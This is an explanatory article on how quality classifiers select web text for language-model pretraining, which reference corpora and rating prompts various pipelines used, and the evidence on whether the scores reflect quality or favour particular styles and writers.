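# Quality classifiers for pretraining data: whose writing they favour and whether they stop poisoned text

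## What does a quality classifier do to the text a model learns from?

A quality classifier is a small statistical model that scores documents by their worth as training text. Developers of large language models run these classifiers over billions of web pages and use the scores to choose which pages a new model will learn from, and how many times. A developer either picks examples of good writing or tells another language model what to rate highly, and the classifier applies that judgement to the rest of the web.

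Language models first learn from text in pretraining, the largest stage of their training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token slightly more probable, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. Beam, for example, was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the company Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

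Some companies collect web pages for training themselves, but most open datasets start from Common Crawl, a public archive that a non-profit organisation has been adding to since 2007. According to Common Crawl, the October 2026 crawl alone holds 2.16 billion pages. Much of the archive is gibberish, boilerplate or duplicate pages. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 of these crawls into FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens. They warn that unnatural text can harm a model, but that too much filtering can leave too little to train on.

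### One page through the pipeline

Developers turn the archive into a dataset with a curation pipeline, a sequence of programs that each discard or clean something. The order and details vary, but *FLUX* (2026), which describes one such pipeline, calls the core design of existing ones "largely homogeneous", so one example page can illustrate how they generally work. Suppose someone in a small town writes a blog post complaining that the council has put off a vote on a new bridge.

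The crawler saved the post as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a page. The HTML contains four paragraphs of writing, along with a menu, a cookie notice and some advertisements, and text extraction has to find the four paragraphs. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but Penedo and colleagues found too much leftover menu text in it, and they got better test models by training on text they extracted from the HTML themselves.

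A small classifier called a language identifier then estimates the probability that the post is in English. FineWeb keeps pages that score 0.65 or above. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.99 in other pipelines, but for different identifiers, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

Rule-based filters come next, applying fixed tests to surface features such as length, repetition or symbols. FineWeb drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, or if about two thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules could remove a blog post written in short, unpunctuated lines before any quality classifier runs. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a traditional set of rules with a relaxed set on the same 39.1 billion pages. The traditional set kept 32.6% of the pages and the relaxed set kept 87.3%. The relaxed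 set exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from all the rules, because a page full of formulas tends to fail a test that counts letters.

Deduplication removes repeated pages, which accumulate partly because crawlers return to old addresses. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.16 billion pages, of which only 668 million came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. One program computes a short fingerprint of each page's text and keeps only one page per fingerprint. Another looks for near-copies, which share most of their short word sequences.

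Only now does the post get its quality score. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts along the way:

| Stage | Documents left (billions) | Share of the crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Initial collection | 252.6 | 100% |
| After rules and English filter | 38.8 | 15.4% |
| After exact deduplication | 12.8 | 5.1% |
| After near-duplicate removal | 9.8 | 3.9% |
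| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 | 3.8% |
| After selection by topic and quality score | 3.15 | 1.2% |

So most pages are removed before the score has any effect. But deduplication keeps one copy of each text, so it removes little distinct writing. The classifier then scores mostly readable, distinct English documents, of which the Olmo developers used about a third. They also chose documents by topic, so the score does not account for all of that last cut.

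Beam's figures better separate the effect of the rules from that of the classifier. Reflection's rules cut the deduplicated English web text from 47.0 to 14.9 trillion tokens, and its classifier then cut it to 6.7 trillion, removing over half of what was left.

### Rules, perplexity and classifiers

Held, in *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture on training data, sorts filters into three types, one of which is rules. Rules take little compute and anyone can inspect them, but they let well-punctuated nonsense through. They can also depend on a model's judgement. For Beam, Reflection had a language model rate thousands of sample pages in each subject area from 0 to 4, then searched for the rules that raised the average rating most relative to the share of text they removed.

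A second type of filter uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 50 means that, on average, the model predicts each next word no better than an even guess among 50 words. Developers train a simple language model on a source they trust, usually Wikipedia, and drop web pages with high perplexity under that model. A page can fail because it is garbled or because its author's style differs from Wikipedia's.

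The third type is the trained classifier, which learns from examples of both wanted and unwanted text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested several filters on the same crawl, training a model of 1.4 billion parameters on the output of each. They averaged results over 22 tasks, with 0 meaning random guessing and 100 a perfect score. Rules and deduplication alone gave 27.5. Prompting a language model to say whether each page was helpful gave 28.6, perplexity filtering 29.0, and a simple word-based classifier 30.2. The gaps are small, and the team could not fully explore how much results vary from run to run. Still, the word-based classifier is appealing because it did at least as well as filters that need more computation.

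The scoring model must be small to limit computation, because it has to run over the entire collection, whereas the model that eventually trains on the data processes only the part that survives. Even with a small model, Penedo and colleagues needed 6,000 hours on H100s, a high-end AI chip, to score the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. The large model whose ratings the small one had learned to imitate rated only 460,000 pages. Many pipelines use fastText, an open-source word-based classifier that needs even less computation and runs on ordinary processors, as *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) points out.

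### How words add up to a score

To train the simplest type of classifier, developers collect two sets of text. The first is the reference corpus, which contains texts they chose as examples of high quality. The second is a random sample of the raw crawl, all labelled "low quality" regardless of merit. An algorithm then gives each word a weight and adjusts the weights until texts from the first set tend to get high totals and texts from the second set low ones.

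The classifier is often good at telling the reference corpus from the web crawl. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, using about 240 million words from each source, and it classified 91.7% of unseen documents correctly. But the developers then apply the classifier to more of the crawl, where the correct answer is always "crawl", so a perfect classifier would reject every page. As Held observes, the filter keeps only the web pages that the classifier mistakes for the reference corpus.

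The arithmetic is short. If *b* is a constant, *w* the weight of a word and *n* the number of times it occurs, the total is

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*n*₁ + *w*₂*n*₂ + …

and the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)) turns that total into a probability between 0 and 1. A total of zero gives 0.5. The result is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the text came from the reference corpus and not from the crawl.

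Take a classifier with *b* = −1.0 and the following weights, all of them invented for illustration, with zero for every other word:

| Word | Invented weight |
|---|---|
| according | +1.6 |
| postponed | +0.9 |
| council | +0.5 |
| I | −0.7 |
| lol | −1.8 |

A newspaper reports, "The council postponed the vote, according to officials." The sentence's total is −1.0 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.0, and its score is 0.88. The blogger writes, "lol the council put off the vote again, I knew it." That sentence's total is −1.0 + 0.5 − 1.8 − 0.7 = −3.0, and its score is 0.05.

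Both sentences report the same event. The only weighted word they share, "council", adds the same amount to each, so the whole gap comes from the rest of the wording. Without "lol", the blogger's sentence would score 0.23. If the vote went ahead on schedule, the newspaper's sentence would be false but would still score 0.88, because the sum doesn't depend on what the council did.

Real classifiers have far more weights, often including some for word pairs, so that "put off" can count separately from "put" and "off". The negative weight on "I" has some empirical support. In a sample of opinion pieces from American high school newspapers, Gururangan and colleagues found that the use of first- or second-person pronouns was associated with scores about 5 percentage points lower, after controlling for topic and length. Some newer classifiers first use a small neural network to turn the whole page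 into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Their last step can still be a weighted sum, as in the classifier that Penedo's team used to select educational pages from FineWeb.

The technique is much older than large language models. *Efficient and Effective Spam Filtering and Re-ranking for Large Web Datasets* (2010) presents a web spam filter that adds up weights in the same way, with what the paper calls a "brutally simple" approach to features.

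### What a threshold does

A score removes nothing by itself. Developers have to decide what to do with it, and they have used at least three methods.

The GPT-3 filter drew a new random threshold for each document, so low-scoring pages sometimes got in. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, the filter kept a document if a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most values are small and a few are large, exceeded one minus the document's score. With the version of the distribution in that paper's code, a document with score *p* has a (2 − *p*)^(−α) chance of staying, where a higher α makes the filter stricter. *The Pile* (2021), an open dataset whose developers copied the method, used α = 3, which would give the newspaper's sentence a 71% chance and the blogger's 13%. This setting kept 24% of the documents in The Pile's crawl data;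 α = 1 would have kept 59%, and α = 9 would have kept 6%.

A fixed threshold excludes every page that scores below it. Developers usually start from the amount of text they want and set the cut-off to match, so whether a page is kept depends on how its score compares with those of other pages. Li and colleagues chose the top 10% for the DataComp-LM dataset after trying looser cut-offs. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 on the 22 tasks with the top 10%, 39.8 with the top 15% and 38.7 with the top 20%. Longer training runs need more text, so the best cut-off for them may be looser. In Reflection's tests for Beam, the best cut-off moved from the top 15% of web text in the smallest runs to the top 30% in the largest, and the company kept 45% for the final model.

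At a 10% retention rate, the classifier's ranking removes nine in ten of the pages that reach it, and a different classifier could have kept a different tenth. Strict cuts also magnify modest differences between groups of writers. If two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the second group's average is half a standard deviation lower, a cut that keeps half of the first group's pages keeps 31% of the second's. A stricter cut that keeps 10% of the first group's pages keeps fewer than 4% of the second's.

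The most recent pipelines also use the score to set how often a page appears in the training data. *Olmo 3* divides its web text into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality bands. An example curve in the report drops the bottom 40% of the text and includes the top 5% seven times. Under that curve, the model might train seven times on the newspaper's report of the vote and never on the blogger's post about it.

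If a quality classifier's score measures similarity to texts that somebody chose, the pages it rejects will disproportionately belong to people who write differently, and it matters who those people are. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies an assumption behind these pipelines, that a document's surface quality reflects its content. This raises a separate worry that someone who plants false or harmful text on the web, hoping a model will train on it, might get it past the classifier by writing it well.

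## Which texts have developers chosen as the standard of quality?

A newspaper report can outscore a blog post about the same vote because of its wording. A real classifier gets its word weights from example texts chosen by its developers, and those choices have changed. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that were popular on Reddit. The main open datasets since 2024 rely on answers to questions, or on pages that a large language model rated highly.

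Six published designs show how the choice changed. GPT-3's filter is the oldest. *LLaMA* (2023) describes the filter Meta built for its model of that name, and *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes one from the chip company Nvidia. The other three come from DataComp-LM, usually shortened to DCLM; FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb; and Dolma 3, the training data for the Olmo 3 models.

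| Design | Examples of quality | Contrasting examples | Type of model | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books, pages linked from Reddit | Raw Common Crawl | Logistic regression on word counts | A random selection that favours high scores |
| LLaMA | Pages that Wikipedia cites | Random web pages | Linear classifier | Pages classed as citations |
| DCLM | Synthetic instructions with responses, popular Reddit explanations | Web text that had already passed rules | fastText | Top 10% |
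| FineWeb-Edu | Web pages that a Llama model rated highly for teaching | Web pages that it rated low | Linear regression on embeddings | Scores of 3 or more out of 5 |
| Nemotron-CC | Pages that two other models rated highly, plus DCLM's examples | Pages that they rated low, plus DCLM's | Two linear regressions and fastText | Everything, in five grades |
| Dolma 3 | DCLM's examples plus chatbot conversations | Web text that had already passed rules | fastText | A different share of each of 24 topics |

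### Wikipedia, books and Reddit votes

GPT-3's developers started from WebText, a collection of web pages linked to by Reddit users that OpenAI had made for its previous model, GPT-2. According to Lucy and colleagues, a link qualified if it had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's tally of votes for and against. A page could therefore count as high quality because a few people liked a post that linked to it.

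The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* calls WebText "a proxy for high-quality documents". OpenAI trained its classifier with WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web as positive examples, and unfiltered Common Crawl as negative ones. Reddit voters had already done some of the selection for WebText, as had volunteer editors for Wikipedia and publishers for the books.

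The classifier was a logistic regression, which is the weighted sum from the bridge-vote example. It used a formula to assign every word to one of a fixed number of slots, each with a weight. This avoids storing a vocabulary, but two unrelated words sometimes share a weight.

OpenAI then used the scores in the lottery described earlier, keeping a document if a random Pareto draw exceeded one minus its score. The team set α to 9, which gives a document with score *p* a (2 − *p*)^(−9) chance of staying:

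| Score | Calculation | Chance of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9^(−9) | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.5^(−9) | 2.6% |
| 0.9 | 1.1^(−9) | 42% |

Only a text that scores 1 is certain to be kept. The newspaper's sentence about the bridge, which scored 0.88, would have a 36% chance, and the blogger's, which scored 0.05, would have a chance of about 1 in 400. Both chances are far lower than under the more lenient setting that *The Pile* used.

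Low-scoring pages can still make up a large share of the text kept by this random selection, because there are so many of them. If a crawl held 100 pages with a score of 0.1 for every page with a score of 0.9, the low-scoring pages would make up about 42% of the pages kept from those two groups. OpenAI meant to take mostly high-scoring documents while letting in some that were unlike the reference corpus. It chose α = 9 to match the spread of scores that the classifier gave to WebText.

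*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) notes that OpenAI hadn't released any of GPT-3's data or models, so researchers who wanted to study its quality filter had to build a substitute. The Pile's developers built theirs with fastText, counting word pairs as well as single words. They first tried their whole collection as the positive examples, including research papers and computer code, but found that this gave low sensitivity. They settled on OpenWebText2 alone, a public imitation of WebText, so their standard of quality still reflected the choices of Reddit's voters but no longer those of Wikipedia's editors.

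For LLaMA, Meta dropped Reddit and trained a linear classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references from random web pages. It then discarded the pages that the classifier did not class as references. GPT-3's developers had used Wikipedia's own articles. A cited page is more likely to be a news story, a journal article or a government document than an encyclopedia entry, and Wikipedia's editors are supposed to pick their sources for reliability. But the classifier uses only the text of the cited pages. It can learn the vocabulary of newspapers and official reports, but the text may not show why an editor trusted a particular page.

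### Answers to questions

Li and colleagues tried a mixture of Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books as positive examples, to approximate the examples used for GPT-3. They got better benchmark results from two sources that look much less like published writing, and used those for DCLM.

One is OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and questions with responses, mostly written by language models. The other, ELI5, comes from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, where people ask for simple explanations and other users vote on the replies. Li's team used the replies with high scores. WebText also relied on Reddit votes, but those were for posts that linked to somebody else's page, while the votes in ELI5 are for the explanation itself.

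DCLM and GPT-3 also used different negative examples. GPT-3's came from raw crawl data, full of menus and gibberish, so a classifier could score well partly by learning to spot junk. DCLM's came from RefinedWeb, which had already been through language identification, rule-based filtering and deduplication. With most of the junk gone, the remaining difference is more between explanatory answers and other readable prose, such as product descriptions, local news or personal blogs. Li and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on about 400,000 documents in total and kept the top-scoring 10% of the crawl.

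A page can pass such a filter with a score that looks very low. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI, when preparing data for its OLMo 2 models, applied the DCLM classifier to web text with a threshold of about 0.033 and kept 65.6% of it. Read as a probability, a score of 0.04 means that the page almost certainly isn't an instruction response or a Reddit explanation, but the page still passes because the developers only need the scores to rank pages.

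### A prompt about schoolteaching

For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used a large language model's ratings as the standard of quality instead of collecting examples of good writing. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate the educational value of 460,000 random FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. They borrowed the idea from Meta and Microsoft, which had used it on unpublished datasets for Llama 3 and Phi-3.

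The team then trained a small model, a linear regression on page embeddings, to predict the ratings, using 410,000 of them as examples. They rounded each page's predicted score to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more, so a prediction above about 2.5 was enough. This reduced FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

On the other 50,000 pages, the small model reached an F1 score of 82% at this cut-off. F1 combines the share of the model's picks that are right with the share of all right pages that it picks, where "right" means that Llama gave the page at least 3. The small model therefore copies Llama fairly well, but the score doesn't measure whether a teacher would agree with either model.

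Since Llama's ratings are the standard, the wording of the prompt matters a good deal. Penedo's team published it in full. It describes a scale on which points add up:

| Point | What earns it | Faults that it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic | Advertising and other irrelevant material |
| 2 | Some elements that bear on education | Superficial coverage, disorganised or incoherent writing, poor fit with educational standards |
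| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula, in coherent prose, like an introductory textbook section | Gaps, some extraneous information, concepts too complex for grade school |
| 4 | Substantial teaching material in a clear and consistent style, like a textbook chapter, perhaps with exercises and solutions | A little irrelevant information |
| 5 | Detailed reasoning and thorough insight in writing that is easy to follow, perfectly suited to young pupils | None |

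The team tried several formats and found that the additive one worked best, because Llama could consider each criterion and build up the score. But the criteria aren't really separate. The wording for the second point describes a page that may be disorganised and incoherent, though a well-organised page presumably earns that point too. In effect, each criterion describes a whole page that is slightly closer to a textbook than the last.

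The prompt specifies teaching "from primary school to grade school levels", two terms that mean roughly the same level in American usage. In the main text, Penedo and colleagues give the intended level as grade school and middle school, which would extend it to about age 14. They chose this level to try to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as the abstracts of research papers.

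As a result, a lucid university lecture on quantum mechanics should miss the fourth and fifth points because it is too advanced. It can still get into the dataset, because three points are enough and the third allows for concepts beyond grade school. With a cut-off of 4 instead of 3, the dataset would have leaned much more towards children's material.

The prompt has no criterion for accuracy, evidence, sources or the author's expertise. Llama may well give a lower score for an error it detects, but the prompt doesn't include an instruction to check for errors, and a clear, well-structured lesson with the wrong dates would fit the wording of every level. The prompt also doesn't define a "clear and consistent writing style", so the rating depends on Llama's interpretation. Llama has to justify each rating in up to 100 words, but the small model is trained only on the number.

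The educational scale does not list fiction, conversation, personal experience or ordinary news among the kinds of writing that earn points. Of the two accounts of the postponed bridge vote, the newspaper's scores much higher than the blogger's on a scale of likeness to edited publications. On the educational scale, both would probably get only one or two points, since neither introduces a concept from a school curriculum. A page explaining how town councils make decisions would score higher than both, even if it never mentioned an actual council.

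### Combining several standards

DCLM and FineWeb-Edu each discard around 90% of their text, but not the same 90%. Su and colleagues considered this wasteful. They estimated that each classifier found only around a tenth of the high-quality text in the crawl, too little for the very long training runs that developers now use.

Su's team combined three classifiers. To build the first two, they reused the 460,000 pages from FineWeb-Edu, had two other models, Mistral 8x22B-Instruct and Nvidia's Nemotron-340B-Instruct, rate them for educational value, and trained a linear regression on each set of ratings. The third was DCLM's classifier, which they used unchanged. The three classifiers score pages on different scales, so the team converted each score to a rank from 0 to 19, with about 5% of documents at each rank. A page's final score is the highest of its three ranks. For example, if the two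 educational classifiers rank a page at 6 and 9 but DCLM's ranks it at 19, its final score is 19.

This rule is lenient, because a page has to satisfy only one of the standards. The top rank would hold about 5% of documents if the three classifiers always agreed, and about 15% if they never agreed on a top page. It held 12.6% of the tokens, which suggests that the classifiers often picked different pages as the best, though the comparison is loose because documents vary in length.

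Su's team then used benchmark results to sort the 20 ranks into five grades. They took a model with 8 billion parameters that was 70% of the way through its training and, for each rank, continued the training with that rank's pages making up 34% of the mixture. They then compared the average results on nine tasks. The top rank became "high" and the next one "medium-high". Ranks 12 to 17, with 46% of the tokens, became "medium". The "low" grade held 9% of the tokens and contained only pages that all three classifiers had placed in the bottom 35%.

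The published dataset includes even the low-grade pages, along with rewritten versions of many of them. To remove noise and errors, Su and colleagues had a smaller model, Mistral NeMo 12B, rewrite about 403 billion tokens of low-grade text in the style of Wikipedia, which produced 336 billion tokens of cleaner prose. If the blogger's post about the bridge landed in this grade, the dataset might contain two accounts of the postponed vote, one in the blogger's words and one in the style of an encyclopedia. Wikipedia, which GPT-3's filter had used to decide which pages to keep, is used here as a style guide for rewriting the pages that scored worst.

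The Allen Institute also combined standards for OLMo 2, but more strictly. To choose web text for a late stage of training, its developers used DCLM's threshold together with FineWeb-Edu's scores, which follow the scale Llama had used to rate text for schoolteaching. They tried a cut-off of 3 on that scale, which kept 5.8% of the web text, and a cut-off of 2, which kept 20.3%, more than three times as much.

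For Dolma 3, the institute returned to a single fastText classifier, with a wider set of examples. *Olmo 3* lists the positive examples as DCLM's two sources plus UltraChat, a set of synthetic conversations, and WildChat, a set of real people's conversations with a chatbot. The negative examples are 30 gigabytes of DCLM's version of RefinedWeb. All four positive sources consist of requests and replies, and three contain replies written by language models. This standard favours web pages whose wording resembles a helpful answer.

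Dolma 3 differs most from the earlier designs in how its developers use the scores. They rank each page only against other pages on the same topic, such as politics, and use a separate curve for each topic to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat.

The developers first decide how much text to include from each topic. They train many tiny models, with 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures of topics, test them on a set of benchmark tasks, and use the results to predict which mixture would do best. The winning mixture greatly increased the share of science, mathematics, technology and software. The curve for each topic must then produce the planned amount of text without repeating any page more than seven times.

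Suppose that two topics have 100 billion tokens each, and the plan calls for 150 billion tokens of science and 50 billion of entertainment. Science pages will appear 1.5 times on average and entertainment pages 0.5 times. Developers must therefore drop at least the lowest-ranked half of the entertainment text, and more if they repeat the best pages. A page that ranks just below the middle of its topic could get in if it is about volcanoes but not if it is about a television series, regardless of how the classifier scored the two. Through their benchmarks, the developers have chosen how much each subject is worth as well as a standard of writing, which is all they would choose with a single threshold for the whole web.

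### From editors and voters to a rating model

GPT-3's and LLaMA's developers relied on judgements that people had made for other reasons. Wikipedia's editors were writing an encyclopedia, and Reddit's users were sharing links they found interesting. The developers assumed that whatever those people liked would also be good for a language model, and that a classifier could then find more pages like it without anyone having to define "good".

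Penedo's team wrote FineWeb-Edu's standard into a prompt. A developer can describe in a prompt exactly the property they want, and can change the standard by editing a sentence and running the rater again. Anyone who dislikes the standard can read the prompt and point to the line they object to. The rated examples also come from the web, so FineWeb-Edu's small model learns how one web page differs from another, whereas a classifier trained on Wikipedia learns partly how an encyclopedia differs from a web page, including trivial habits of layout and phrasing.

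But the scores also depend on how Llama applies phrases in the written standard, such as "coherent" and "relevant to school curricula". That depends on its training data, which included text that an educational classifier had helped to select. The small model then approximates Llama's scores. Editors and voters still have some influence, since people wrote the texts that Llama learned from, but it has become much harder to say whose judgement a given score reflects. DCLM and Dolma 3 fall in between, because their examples include some that people voted for or asked for and some that a model wrote.

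Developers of all the designs since 2024 have used benchmarks to settle what counts as quality. Li's team kept the reference corpus that gave better test results, Penedo's team chose a cut-off of 3 in the same way, and Su's team used tests to name the grades. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which studies how to choose sites for a crawler to visit, scores pages with the DCLM classifier, a faster version of FineWeb-Edu's and three from Nemotron-CC, so the 2024 designs were still in use in October 2026. The paper defines quality as a classifier's prediction of how useful a page will be for pretraining. It describes that prediction as only a proxy for benchmark performance, not a measure of the document's intrinsic merit.

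### What laboratories disclose

The designs in the table are unusual because they are public. Penedo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often treat their curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". Even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters anyone can download, came with little documentation of their pretraining data.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives more detail but does not state the standard itself. The company had a language model judge whether each of several hundred thousand pages was worth keeping, yes or no. It drew these pages from a sample of 522 million, including extra pages in rare formats and extra pages that an earlier classifier had given middling or high scores. It then trained a small in-house classifier to imitate the language model's judgments.

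Reflection also tested the older public classifiers, and they did badly by its standard:

| Test | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection's labels, fastText | Reflection's labels, in-house model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages, labelled by the judge (AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Difficult pages, picked by hand (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Order of about 100 pages (rank correlation) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

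AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. DCLM's ranking of the roughly 100 pages in the last test was therefore almost unrelated to the ranking Reflection wanted.

These results don't establish that DCLM's standard is worse. Reflection's classifiers learned from the same judge that labelled the ordinary pages, which gives them an advantage there, and another language model produced the reference ranking. The hand-picked set is better evidence because people labelled it. The judge agreed closely with their labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But the set is small, and Reflection deliberately filled it with pages that classifiers tend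 to misjudge, such as well-written documents on taboo subjects. Reflection gave more weight to tests in which it trained models on the pages each classifier chose, and its own came out ahead in those.

According to the report, Reflection applies a quality threshold to English web pages and to pages on science and engineering. It removes code pages only if they both fail a rule and have a low quality score, and it doesn't use a quality classifier on mathematics pages.

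Reflection does not say what criteria its judge applied. It calls the judge only "a strong LLM" and describes the prompt as handwritten, without naming the model or printing the prompt. GPT-3's developers did not release their classifier, but they named the sources it was trained on, so outsiders could build a rough copy. Reflection's readers can learn how faithfully a small model reproduces the judge's decisions, but not whether the judge's prompt favours textbook prose, as FineWeb-Edu's does.

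## Do the scores measure quality, or likeness to a chosen style?

Developers who call a page "high quality" can mean at least three things: that it resembles a reference corpus, that training on it raises a model's test scores, or that it is good by some human standard, such as accuracy or literary merit. A quality classifier measures only resemblance, either to example texts or to pages that a language model rated highly. Researchers have to test whether the pages it scores highly are also more useful for training or better by a human standard.

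Quality and likeness to a chosen style can differ, even for a single sentence. The newspaper's report of the postponed bridge vote would score just as highly if it were false. And a worksheet of questions about local government might improve a model's exam results more than any news report would.

### The argument that every standard favours someone's language

Gururangan and colleagues argue that nobody can choose a reference corpus neutrally. They borrow the sociolinguistic term "language ideology", which means a shared, often unstated belief about language that people use to justify treating some ways of speaking or writing as better than others. One example is the assumption that newspaper English is inherently clearer than other varieties.

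People write differently depending on their age, community and where they live, so any set of example texts represents some people's writing more than others'. Even if the developers only wanted to remove junk, a classifier trained on that set gives higher scores to similar writing, and the language model then learns more from people who write that way.

The team reviewed whose writing the usual sources contain. Wikipedia has had a shortage of female editors for years, and its editors are less likely to come from rural areas. In an open copy of WebText, 1% of the 311,000 websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the most common sites were British and American news outlets such as the BBC and the Guardian. In 2016, 71% of the Reddit users whose votes selected those pages were male, and 59% were between 18 and 29.

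Gururangan's team concludes that no corpus is truly general-purpose. But they accept that developers must select text somehow, and that the right selection depends on the model's purpose. They ask developers to state and justify their criteria, and point out that GPT-3's developers cited Wikipedia as an example of high-quality text without explaining why.

By this argument, a reference corpus will favour some writers, but how much it favours them has to be measured. The same study found that articles from schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored somewhat higher.

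### The reply that quality is whatever improves the model

Developers have a straightforward answer, which is that they don't care about prestige, only about results. Li and colleagues judge a dataset by training a model on it and running 53 tests. Penedo and colleagues call their own approach "primarily empirical". On this view, Wikipedia is a good reference corpus only if it leads to good models, and Li's team found that it is not an especially good one. They trained four fastText classifiers with different positive examples, kept the top 10% of pages under each, and trained a model of about 7 billion parameters on each selection:

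| Examples of quality | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic instructions and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, so the differences in the last column are hard to interpret. The averages in the middle column are more informative. These developers were not simply attached to encyclopedias and books, since they dropped them for chatbot answers and Reddit posts.

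Li's team also checked whether people can recognise useful training text. Sixteen annotators judged 499 documents, and a filter's agreement with them did not correlate with how well it worked. The team concluded that human judgements have "only limited value" for this purpose. So usefulness to a model and worth to a reader are different properties, at least for documents like these.

But somebody has to choose the tests. Penedo's team found that educational filtering raised a model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%, and on MMLU from 33% to 37%. In their rating prompt, they had asked for material suited to schoolchildren, so the ARC score probably rose partly because the filter matched the test. They chose a cut-off of 3 because it gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and reasoning and other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most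 plausible continuation of an everyday description. A developer who cared more about everyday descriptions might have chosen a different cut-off.

Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that they used only academic benchmarks, and that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable. The developers' reply therefore moves the value judgement from the choice of reference corpus to the choice of tests. This is still an improvement, because anyone can see which tests a developer used and run others. But it doesn't answer Gururangan's point, because a list of school and university exams also reflects a view about which knowledge and kinds of language matter.

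### A 2020 design against three human standards

Gururangan and colleagues tested how well a text's resemblance to the chosen style predicts people's judgement of its quality. They used their rebuilt version of the GPT-3 filter to score news articles, exam essays and prize-winning books that people had already judged.

For the news test, the researchers took a published list of outlets rated for factual reliability and scored about 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. They compared the two sets of scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. The result was p = 0.085, which means that if reliability made no difference to the scores, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 8.5% of the time. The researchers concluded that the scores did not differ.

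The samples are large, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain this result. With this many articles, a p-value of 0.085 corresponds to a gap of at most about 2 percentage points between the shares of reliable and unreliable articles that pass, whatever cut-off a developer picks. The test's main weakness is that the ratings apply to outlets, not individual articles. An unreliable outlet may publish plenty of accurate stories, which would blur any difference.

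The essays came from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL), which many universities use for admissions. Across 12,100 essays, the correlation between the examiners' grades and the filter's scores was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. This means that the grades account for only about 1.4% of the variation in the scores. The question that the candidate was answering mattered far more:

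| Comparison, holding the other factor constant | Average difference in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| High-graded essays against low-graded ones | 7.5 |
| Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate against essays on whether to travel in a group | 69.5 |

A poor essay about advertising would therefore usually outscore an excellent one about travel. Answers to the travel question tended to describe personal experiences, using words like "I" and "we" that are rarer in encyclopedias and news reports.

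The team found that subject had a similar effect on the scores of opinion pieces from American high school newspapers. After controlling for length and pronouns, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Political and sports news are both common in WebText, so a classifier could easily learn to treat their vocabulary as a sign of quality.

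The books had all won Pulitzer Prizes, but the filter favoured the non-fiction and novels over the poetry and plays, which scored even lower than a collection of self-published novels. Some of the books came from Books3, a large collection that had also supplied a third of the filter's positive examples. If this overlap affected the books' scores, it should have raised them.

Disagreement with these human standards doesn't prove that the filter is wrong. As the team points out, the standards also reflect language ideologies. By 2016, white authors had won 84% of Pulitzer Prizes, and male authors had also won 84%. The filter's purpose matters too. OpenAI wanted to separate usable text from the rubbish in a raw crawl, such as cookie notices. Everything in these three tests is readable prose or verse, so a filter could do badly on them and still be good at removing rubbish.

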